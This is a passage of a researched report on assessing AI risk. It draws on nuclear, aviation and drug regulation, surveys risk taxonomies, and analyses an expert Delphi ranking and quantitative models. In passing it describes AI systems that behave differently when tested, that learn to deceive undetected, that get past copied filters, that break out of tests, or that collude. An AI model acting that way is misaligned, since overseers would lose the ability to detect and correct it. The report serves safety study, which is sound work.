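The accident record looks worse than any of these figures. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted by the end of 2012: two at Saint-Laurent (France), one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald (East Germany), and three at Fukushima (Japan). By then, the world's reactors had operated for 15,247 reactor-years.

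Other counts use different definitions. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes experimental reactors, and *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) has a shorter list of three to five events. The industry's count, in the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, covers only accidents the industry considers major.

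| What counts as an accident | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant melting in a commercial reactor | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 reactor-years |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 reactor-years |
| Core melts, including experimental reactors, with Fukushima as one | 10 | about 19,000 | 1,900 reactor-years |
| The shorter list of core damage events | 3 to 5 | 10,000 to 15,000 | 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years |
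| Major accidents only (Chernobyl and Fukushima) | 2 | over 20,000 | 10,000 reactor-years |

Only the last row comes close to the American figure, and it leaves out Three Mile Island, even though the core melted there. If the true frequency were one accident per 10,000 reactor-years and accidents were independent, 15,247 reactor-years would bring 1.5 accidents on average, and the chance of six or more would be about one in 200. So the worldwide frequency over the whole period was almost certainly higher.

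This does not show that American reactors miss their goal today, because only one of Raju's eight accidents was in the United States and four happened before the NRC's advisers proposed the figure. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, which counts a wider class of costly accidents, finds that they became much rarer after Chernobyl and have been about as frequent since. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) compares successive generations of reactors and finds that newer designs have lower calculated core damage frequencies. Areva, a French manufacturer, put the frequency for its EPR design at about one in 1.4 million, but Raju thinks the accident record makes such numbers impossible to believe.

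A numerical goal for AI would need an agreed list of disasters and a unit of exposure, such as one year of a model's operation. Showing that a model met the goal would take far more operating experience than anyone has. The model would have to run for about 30,000 years without a disaster to give 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one was below one in 10,000. Running thousands of copies at once would shorten this by less than the number of copies suggests, because the copies share the same flaws.

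### Defences that fail together

In 1966, during licensing reviews for two large American reactors, experts realised that a molten core might burn through its vessel and then breach the containment building, so the last layer of protection could fail because the earlier ones had. General Electric proposed to rely instead on emergency cooling with so many backup components that a meltdown would not be credible. Clifford Beck, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), objected that the company did not see the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". The AEC kept the containment building but relaxed the requirement that it survive a complete failure of emergency cooling.

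Backups of the same kind offer less protection than they would if they failed independently. Raju illustrates this with Fukushima, where the tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

Layers of protection for an AI system might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, a separate program that filters its answers, staff who watch for suspicious accounts, and suppliers who screen orders for synthetic DNA. Beck's objection applies here too, because if the filter is a copy of the model it checks, a trick that gets past one will probably get past the other. A developer would need to test each layer with the others switched off and include some that do not depend on AI, such as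 the supplier's check on who is buying.

### Inspectors from other power stations

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission concluded that obeying government rules was not enough to ensure safety and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and Pate's *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* presents it as their response. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *40 Years After Three Mile Island, Nuclear Plants Are Among the Safest* describes INPO's peer audits, in which people who run similar reactors travel from site to site and criticise one another's practices. After Chernobyl, the industry set up a worldwide counterpart to INPO.

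INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls it an unusually effective case of self-regulation. Its inspections add financial pressure because they affect the premiums that utilities pay to their mutual insurer. As Reddy explains, American law also makes every reactor operator pay extra premiums after a major accident at any plant. This partly solves the problem of a company that can cause more damage than it can pay for, and it gives each utility a reason to care how safely others run their plants. Reputation has a similar effect, because a meltdown at one plant turns the public against all of them.

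Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the country has not had a nuclear accident since 1979. Some of the credit belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which also tightened its rules. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes half-built plants that went broke under the stricter standards. INPO membership is voluntary, and Camacho found that several start-ups with new reactor designs are reluctant to join.

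The AI equivalent would be engineers from one company inspecting another's security and testing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies, like nuclear utilities, share a reputation, so a disaster at one would hurt them all. But in 1979 most nuclear utilities had regional monopolies and lost little by showing each other their procedures. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. They would need inspectors they trust with secrets, permission under competition law, and probably an insurer or regulator that penalizes companies that stay out.

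### A billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) aims to keep the probability of a critical system failure on an airliner below one in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer cannot demonstrate this by flying, because even a thousand aircraft in the air day and night would need more than a century to complete a billion hours. Engineers instead test and model each component and combine the results. The National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), the record of a workshop, points out that tests and models never fully represent the real world. The one-in-a-billion figure is believable largely because a new airliner resembles older ones that have flown for decades.

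Aircraft certification depends on what the manufacturer discloses. Two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people. Behrens and Özcan report that, according to the investigations, Boeing had not shared critical information about the risks. An AI regulator that certified models before release would depend on the developer in the same way, but without the decades of experience with similar designs that aviation regulators have.

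Aviation's ways of learning from failure would be easier to copy. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, so investigators can criticise a certification without criticising their own work. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. A similar board for AI would need legal power to obtain an agent's logs and the exact version of the model, and to interview staff. It could then establish what the agent did and who had approved it. Explaining why the model acted that way would be harder, because investigators cannot read a reason from billions of weights as they can read a pilot's inputs from a flight recorder.

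Crashes are too rare to reveal every hazard, so the airline industry also collects reports of near misses. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) lists voluntary reporting without punishment as a required element of a safety management system, an airline's procedures for finding and handling risks day to day. In the United States, NASA collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, and removes their names. People can admit mistakes to NASA more easily because it has no power over their licences.

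The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposes a confidential database in which AI professionals could raise ethical concerns, and a separate one for users and others affected by AI. Such a scheme would need a host that neither employs nor regulates the people reporting, and legal protection for staff who have signed confidentiality agreements. Unlike a pilot's account of a confusing runway sign, an engineer's account of how a model evaded its safeguards may not be safe to publish, so the scheme would also need rules for reports that could help an attacker.

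Safety reports reduce risk only if someone acts on them. Airlines, manufacturers and the regulator study safety data together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. ISHN's *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation* credits the team with cutting the fatality rate by more than 80% in under ten years, though better aircraft and warning equipment presumably also contributed. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* puts an American airline passenger's risk of death at less than one in 98 million. It suggests a similar team for AI, whose developers mostly work on safety separately.

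### Testing medicines in stages

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thousands of women who had taken the drug thalidomide during pregnancy gave birth to children with severe deformities. The scandal led governments to demand much stronger evidence before a company could sell a medicine. A developer now tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on a few dozen people, then on hundreds and finally on thousands, moving to the next stage only if the previous one went well.

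Regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects, so they may accept harm from a cancer treatment that they would not accept from a headache pill. The manufacturer must show that the benefits outweigh the risks, and an authority such as the US Food and Drug Administration can refuse or withdraw permission to sell the drug.

Drug trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 26% chance of producing at least one case, but about 100 cases will occur among a million patients. Regulators therefore require monitoring after approval. Behrens and Özcan report that in Japan a manufacturer must present its monitoring plan before selling a new drug, and that Danish regulators can revise their judgement of a drug as data come in.

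An AI developer could release a model in stages, much as drug companies test a new medicine, first to its own testers, then to a few vetted organisations and then to the public, with an authority's permission at each stage. The authority would need the power to refuse, regular reports from users, and a rule for which updates count as a new product, since a company can change its model every week, while a pill stays the same after approval. It would also need a way to withdraw the model, which is no longer possible once the developer publishes the weights.

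Staged trials protect people less well when a product can do harm before it is sold. The first volunteers in a drug trial have agreed to take part, and the drug stays in their bodies. An AI agent that breaks out of a test, or a thief who copies the model's weights, can harm strangers while the model is still in the laboratory. An approval system for AI would therefore have to cover training and internal use. Weighing benefits against harms is also harder for AI than for medicine. A patient who risks a drug's side effects also hopes to be cured by it, whereas a model's benefits may go to its users while people in another country suffer the harm.

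### What the comparative studies recommend

Behrens and Özcan wrote their comparison for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. They chose nuclear power, aviation, medicines and food because these industries, like advanced AI, could cause large harm to the public and have effects across borders, and because they have well-developed systems for managing risk. They reviewed the industries' rules in several countries and compared them with AI companies' voluntary policies as of October 2024.

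Behrens and Özcan found that in the older industries, governments decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to prove that they stay within it, while AI companies did both jobs themselves. The older industries' rules also state in advance what happens when a risk is too high. The British nuclear regulator, for example, can stop a plant until the operator has made it safer and submitted a new safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe. The AI policies mostly described both the warning signs and the responses loosely. Behrens and Özcan want governments to set the acceptable level of risk, ideally together. They acknowledge that this is a judgement about trade-offs that no calculation can settle.

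Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful about what companies can do themselves. Their study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative draws on regulatory documents, expert assessments, industry reports, incident statistics and case histories. They take four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to make five recommendations to industry groups and two to national regulators. They conclude that voluntary schemes can use companies' existing expertise to reduce the risks of frontier AI without burdening the companies excessively.

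The two studies conflict less than they seem to. INPO is the best example of a voluntary scheme, and it has always worked alongside a federal regulator that can shut a reactor down. RAND, an American research organisation that studied seven US security regimes, also doubts that self-regulation is adequate when companies compete. However, it warns that very strict rules could keep small firms out.

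Neither study can show which practice made flying or nuclear power safer, because airlines and utilities adopted many practices at about the same time. Behrens and Özcan also chose industries with mature systems, so they learned little about places where similar rules failed. Their main counterexample is banking before 2008, when American regulators trusted financial institutions to manage their own risks.

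### Which practices transfer to AI

The first argument against borrowing from these industries is that AI lacks failure records, which also made it a harder case than the passenger lift. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer writes that AI companies instead have benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into components with known failure rates either, whereas an engineer can draw a fault tree for a pump because she knows its parts.

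AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that a new AI model every few months can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. It concludes that nuclear power, where technology changes slowly, is a poor source of methods for AI.

A hacker can wait for a day when the backup pump is under repair, so the chance of an attack depends on the state of the defences. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent therefore gives the wrong answer. Nuclear regulators recognise this limit, and the French figure for core damage in new reactors, one in 100,000, explicitly excludes malicious acts.

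The most troubling difference is that an AI system, unlike a valve, may behave differently when someone is testing it. The former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that the driver discovers only when she needs it. If developers train a model to pass tests for deception, it may become honest, or it may become better at deceiving without being detected, in which case training has turned an evident failure into a hidden one.

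These objections weigh heavily against copying the numbers, but less against other kinds of borrowing. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* suggests matching each difficulty with a field that already faces it. Banks, whose risks change within seconds, make one person responsible for each type of risk and have those people meet regularly. Cybersecurity analysts assess the attacker and the defences separately. Environmental assessors are used to dealing with harms to outsiders.

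Nuclear history also shows that safety practices can be useful before failure rates are known. Engineers built layered defences in the 1950s because they could not calculate the risk. British operators still have to show that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it was worth, a test that depends less on fixed numbers. A mechanic can report a near miss, and an independent investigator can look into its cause, without knowing how often near misses occur. AI companies could adopt all of these practices now.

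However, without failure rates, nobody can tell how many layers are enough. People can also report only the failures they notice, so a reporting scheme would do little against a model that hides its faults. The older industries deal with this uncertainty by making permission depend on evidence. The former ExxonMobil engineer writes that mature industries do not start an operation unless they can guarantee its safety at the required level of confidence, and concludes that AI companies should not build superintelligence until they can do so safely. Someone who expects less danger from AI could accept that principle and demand less evidence, but would still need an authority that could refuse permission.

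## Expert judgement: how dangers are listed and ranked

Governments have no failure records from which to calculate AI's risks, so they rely heavily on the opinions of people who study AI. Those people first have to agree on a list of dangers, and can then ask which are most likely and which would do the most harm.

### Three ways to divide up the dangers

The AI Risk Repository, a public database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the most detailed of the main lists. It draws 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and groups most of them into 24 categories in seven domains.

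| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security flaws in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
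| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| Failures and limits of AI systems | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

"Loss of consensus reality" means that people no longer agree on basic facts, because each sees content that fits what they already believe. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, for example by colluding.

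The compilers put each risk into the category that fitted it best. Their list includes only dangers that earlier authors had written about. It also mixes different kinds of thing. Fraud is a use of AI, environmental harm is a result, and competitive dynamics, meaning a race between companies or states, is a condition that makes other harms more likely. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, are what engineers call hazards rather than risks.

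Bengio and colleagues sorted risks into only three groups in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, even when nobody misuses it and nothing breaks. In this group, the report discusses jobs and human autonomy, and the 2025 edition also had headings for privacy, copyright and the environment.

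Other writers categorize these risks differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one scheme consisting of misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance, and another consisting of societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Bengio's own three classes of catastrophe were chaos, concentrated power and rogue AI. The choice of categories can affect who has to act. If doctors depend on a diagnostic model and it fails, an official who classifies the case as "malfunction" will turn to the developer, while one who classifies it as "overreliance" may decide to retrain the doctors.

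The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI arranged its July 2026 report by subject, because it assesses the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. Its seven domains are:

- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
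- management, governance and reliability

Child safety, which has no category of its own among MIT's 24, is part of a domain here.

MIT's compilers looked for agreement among documents, while the other two groups had to agree on a text. Bengio and his co-writers had the final say over their text, and the governments' nominees advised them. The writers described disagreements among experts instead of voting on them. The UN panel drew its members from all five of the UN's regions.

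The two groups reach similar conclusions. Bengio and colleagues found that AI's abilities were still improving quickly, though unevenly, and that technical safeguards were getting better but still had significant limitations. The UN panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unconnected groups, because Bengio led the first report and also sits on the UN panel. Neither set of categories ranks the dangers, so a minister with money for one new safeguard would still have to guess where to spend it.

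### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to rank these risks with a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for people to defer to a famous colleague, and reading others' reasons lets them notice that they have misunderstood a question. Koessler (2023) reviewed how finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories assess risk, and thought some of their techniques could help AI companies but were "by no means sufficient". Companies would also have to test what their models can do.

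Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 people from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. In September 2025 the participants rated the risks on MIT's list, skipping those they did not consider themselves expert in. In October and November they could change their ratings after seeing charts of the group's answers, other participants' reasons and summaries of those reasons. Of the original group, 214 completed all three rounds.

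For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. These are three of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
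| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were to judge it by the worst one. They answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

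A ranking needs one number per risk, so the researchers multiplied each level by its probability and added the results:

expected severity = 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + 3 × *p*₃ + 4 × *p*₄ + 5 × *p*₅.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* works through an example in which the chances, from negligible to catastrophic, are 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The expected severity is

0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55,

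or about halfway between minor and substantial harm.

### The results

The table gives the five risks with the highest expected severity and four others that the experts also considered at least 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported the business-as-usual figure for environmental harm and the mitigated figure for false information.

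| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | The same, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |
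| Environmental harm | Below 3.44 | 17% | 12% |
| Misalignment | Below 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |
| Governance failure | Below 3.44 | 14% | 5% to 10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Below 3.44 | Above 11% | 11% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached 10%. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. No risk fell below 5%.

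The order of the top five means little, because only 0.05 of a point separates the first from the fifth. Misalignment and environmental harm would both rank above false information if the ranking were based on the chance of catastrophe. False information is in the top five because of the probability that experts gave to lesser harms.

Some of the experts' comments suggest why five risks stayed high. One wrote that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict because they emerge as developers build larger systems. Another thought that power would stay concentrated because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

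Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid anchoring experts on particular policies, and they acknowledge that the experts may therefore have imagined different ones. The scenario also assumes that companies and governments make the effort. Under it, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls by more than half, but the experts did not have to say how likely competitors were to agree to such measures. Free riding is a reason to expect that they will not, so the figures with mitigations indicate what cooperation might achieve rather than what will probably happen.

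### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts also rated seven types of actor from 1 to 5, once for their vulnerability to each risk and once for their responsibility to deal with it. AI users had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. So did "affected stakeholders", a category that includes people such as loan applicants, who may never use AI themselves. Companies that supply computing power or data mostly had ratings of 2.

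The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, again with median ratings of 4 or 5. They gave affected stakeholders a 2 or 3. Of 14 economic sectors, they considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

The experts agreed most about the extreme cases. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met this test, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The difference is striking because the test is stricter at the top of the scale, where an answer can be one point below the median but not one point above it.

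Some of the remaining disagreement was about values, so more data on AI accidents would not settle it. One expert compared AI developers to knife makers, who would end up selling only blunt knives if courts blamed them for every stabbing. Another wanted to hold cloud providers responsible for biased AI, because the providers decide which tools for detecting bias their customers can get, and at what price.

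The people who can reduce the risks are therefore mostly not the ones who would be harmed, as with the company that declined to spend $10 million on a safeguard because strangers would bear most of the harm. Saeri and colleagues point out that the public also depends on engineers and regulators in aviation and nuclear power, but that in those industries liability, enforcement and compulsory standards push them to act.

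However, the study cannot show which countries are most exposed. A farmer in Malawi and an office worker in California both count as "affected stakeholders", although only the office worker lives under a government that could regulate the leading developers.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The scale gives a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion the same rating, which values each death at $100,000. American government departments usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million, over 100 times as much. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005, but it would have counted as a catastrophe because it did more than $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

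Some of the risks could reach the top level without a sudden disaster. PPC Land quotes a panellist who called the question about inequality "severely flawed". The panellist wrote that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year each lost a year's work to AI, the harm would already be more than $1 million, even if everyone else benefited. The loss would be $10 million, which is "substantial" on the scale. If two million such workers each lost a year's work, the loss would be $100 billion, which is catastrophic on the scale. This helps to explain how unemployment can appear beside biological weapons among the five most stubborn risks.

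It is also unclear whether five years of smaller losses should be added together. An expert on discrimination doubted that mitigations could keep the yearly cost of biased AI below $20 billion. Over five years that would be $100 billion, but someone counting by single years or events would rate the same harm lower. The scale also has no level for a loss of $50 billion, because the researchers raised the lower limit for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion. They did so because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

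Another problem is that the formula for expected severity gives every step up in severity the same weight, although each financial level is roughly 100 times the one below it. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3.0, and its loss is at most $100 million. A risk with a 60% chance of negligible harm and a 40% chance of catastrophe scores only 2.6 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5), although its expected loss is at least $40 billion, or 400 times as much. In MIT FutureTech's example, the 5% chance of catastrophe contributes about a tenth of the score but at least three-quarters of the expected financial loss.

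A government that mainly wants to prevent disasters should therefore look at the chance of catastrophe rather than expected severity. A consumer protection agency, which deals with smaller, more frequent harms, might reasonably prefer expected severity.

### Adding up eighteen risks

The chance that AI will cause at least one catastrophe cannot be calculated from the figures for single risks alone, because it also depends on how much the risks overlap. Suppose 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9^18, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 85%. If all 18 describe the same event, the chance is 10%.

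The risk categories overlap a good deal. If a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, no regulator checks it, and a terrorist uses it to design a virus, the resulting epidemic could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues give a similar example of a risk that belongs to two categories. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

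In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the figures into one. Two days later, in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), their colleague Michael Noetel put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI at "at least" 10%. This is correct but lower than it needs to be, because if dangerous capabilities alone have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance from AI as a whole must be at least 21.5%. The answers give no firm upper limit.

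It is also uncertain which risks exceed the 10% line. The confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so that risk might fall below the line with a different set of experts. The published figures are averages, which a few very worried people can pull upwards. If eight out of ten experts said 3% and the other two said 50%, the average would be 12.4%, even though most of the group thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

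Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that people would treat risks of this size as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The comparison is loose because nuclear safety goals apply to a single reactor, while the panel's figures are for AI across the whole world. The Fukushima accident, which has cost Japan well over $100 billion, also already meets the panel's financial definition of a catastrophe. Thompson's point is much stronger for harms on the scale of a million deaths, but the experts did not give a separate probability for those.

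### Who answered, and compared with what

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through direct invitations, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they approached through invitations and recommendations, 163 took part. They could not track the response through the other two routes. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general.

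The panel was also concentrated in North America and Europe, where 167 of the 211 members who gave a region were based. Three were in Latin America or the Caribbean and two in Africa. This imbalance weakens the ranking most for harms that depend on local conditions. Only nine panel members worked for frontier AI companies.

Since people rated only their own specialities, a different group judged each risk. Transparency had 163 experts and environmental harm only 34. A cyberattack specialist probably knows more about cyberattacks than other people do, but may have chosen the field because cyberattacks seemed especially dangerous. In one question, the whole panel was asked to choose the three risks, out of all 24, that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power with 24%. Competitive dynamics, which its 68 specialists had rated level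 with the most severe risks, was not among the five most common choices. Overreliance came eighth, although it ranked only 20th by severity.

Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves can be harmed, out of their charts because the survey's scale covered only harm to people and their surroundings. They warn readers not to take the low ratings for AI welfare as a judgement that the subject is unimportant.

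In June 2026, a reader, Vasco Grilo, raised a more basic criticism under Slattery's forum post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they hardly changed, AI might not have added to the danger, and people might associate it with every problem just because it is becoming part of everything.

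A panellist had raised much the same difficulty with a medical example. Doctors use a formula to estimate kidney function, and some versions overestimate it for certain groups, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The panellist could not tell whether to count all of this harm or only the part that would not have happened without the formula, since the alternative might be an expensive blood test that those patients could not get either.

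If AI adds only one percentage point to a 15% chance that democracy collapses in many countries, rules for AI developers can remove at most that one point, and governments should put most of their effort elsewhere. The criticism is strongest for inequality and disinformation, which are far older than AI, and weaker for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, which would not exist without it.

### What other panels say

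For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts and leaders from business, government, universities and civil society about 33 global risks. Respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th for the next two years but fifth for the next ten. They ranked conflict between states by economic means, such as sanctions and tariffs, first for the next two years.

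This conflicts with the Delphi study less than it seems to, because the Forum's respondents compared AI with wars and extreme weather, while Saeri's panel compared AI risks only with one another. A danger can rank 30th out of 33 and still have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The Forum also lists misinformation and cyber insecurity separately from AI, and its respondents ranked misinformation second for the next two years. Someone worried mainly about AI-written propaganda could therefore have rated "adverse outcomes of AI" quite low. The jump from 30th to fifth suggests that many respondents expect the harm to come after 2028, when less than half of the Delphi study's five-year period will remain.

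Forecasters in prediction tournaments give much lower probabilities. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Most of the gap may come from how those tournaments defined a catastrophe, which required about 800 million deaths. But Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists in a danger often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. They describe their own results as consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows up to a tenfold difference.

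Nobody yet knows whether forecasters or specialists are better calibrated. A group is well calibrated if, for example, events it calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Forecasters build their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and there has been no AI catastrophe to test either group's predictions. Specialists know more about how an attack might work, but this may make a vivid scenario seem more likely than it is. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which dangers to study and prepare for first, but the percentages are too uncertain to justify an exact budget or a legal limit.

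Expert opinion also dates quickly. In late 2025 one panellist made what seemed a conservative forecast, that by 2030 frontier models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. By November 2026, only a year after the experts gave their last answers, leading models could already complete tasks that take about a working week roughly half the time. That falls short of "reliably", but four years of the forecast period remained.

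## Quantitative models: estimating the chance and size of harm

The Delphi panel had to judge the whole path from an AI risk to a catastrophe in a single step. A quantitative risk model breaks that judgement into smaller ones, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Nuclear engineers developed the approach to study meltdowns, and several groups adapted it to AI in 2025. These groups have taken it furthest for cyberattacks, where at least some records of losses exist.

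### From a scenario to an estimate

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into two parts. The modeller first writes a scenario, a chain of events that leads from a hazard to a harm, and then estimates how likely and how damaging it is. Without a scenario, analysts tend to measure whatever is easiest, such as an AI system's test score, which describes a hazard rather than a risk. They also need the estimates to tell which of two scenarios deserves more money.

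Suppose criminals extort money from companies by shutting down their computers. The modeller splits an attack into three steps: the criminals get into the network, reach the systems that the company depends on, and do damage before anyone stops them. Each step has a probability that assumes the previous step succeeded, and multiplying the three gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The expected loss in a year is then

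criminal groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success.

The table works this out with invented figures, first without AI and then with it.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Chance of getting in | 40% | 50% | × 1.25 |
| Chance of then reaching key systems | 50% | 60% | × 1.2 |
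| Chance of then doing damage | 25% | 40% | × 1.6 |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 5% | 12% | × 2.4 |
| Loss per success | $400,000 | $500,000 | × 1.25 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$20 million** | **$108 million** | **× 5.4** |

The chance of success affects the expected loss most. If AI raised only that chance, the expected loss would rise from $20 million to $48 million. Raising only the number of groups would bring it to $30 million, only the loss per attack to $25 million, and only the number of attempts to $24 million. Of the three steps in an attack, AI changes the chance of success at the last one most. A safeguard that brought that chance back to 25%, such as backups that the criminals cannot reach, would reduce the expected loss with AI from $108 million to $67.5 million.

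A single figure doesn't show how unsure the modeller is, so each input should have a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

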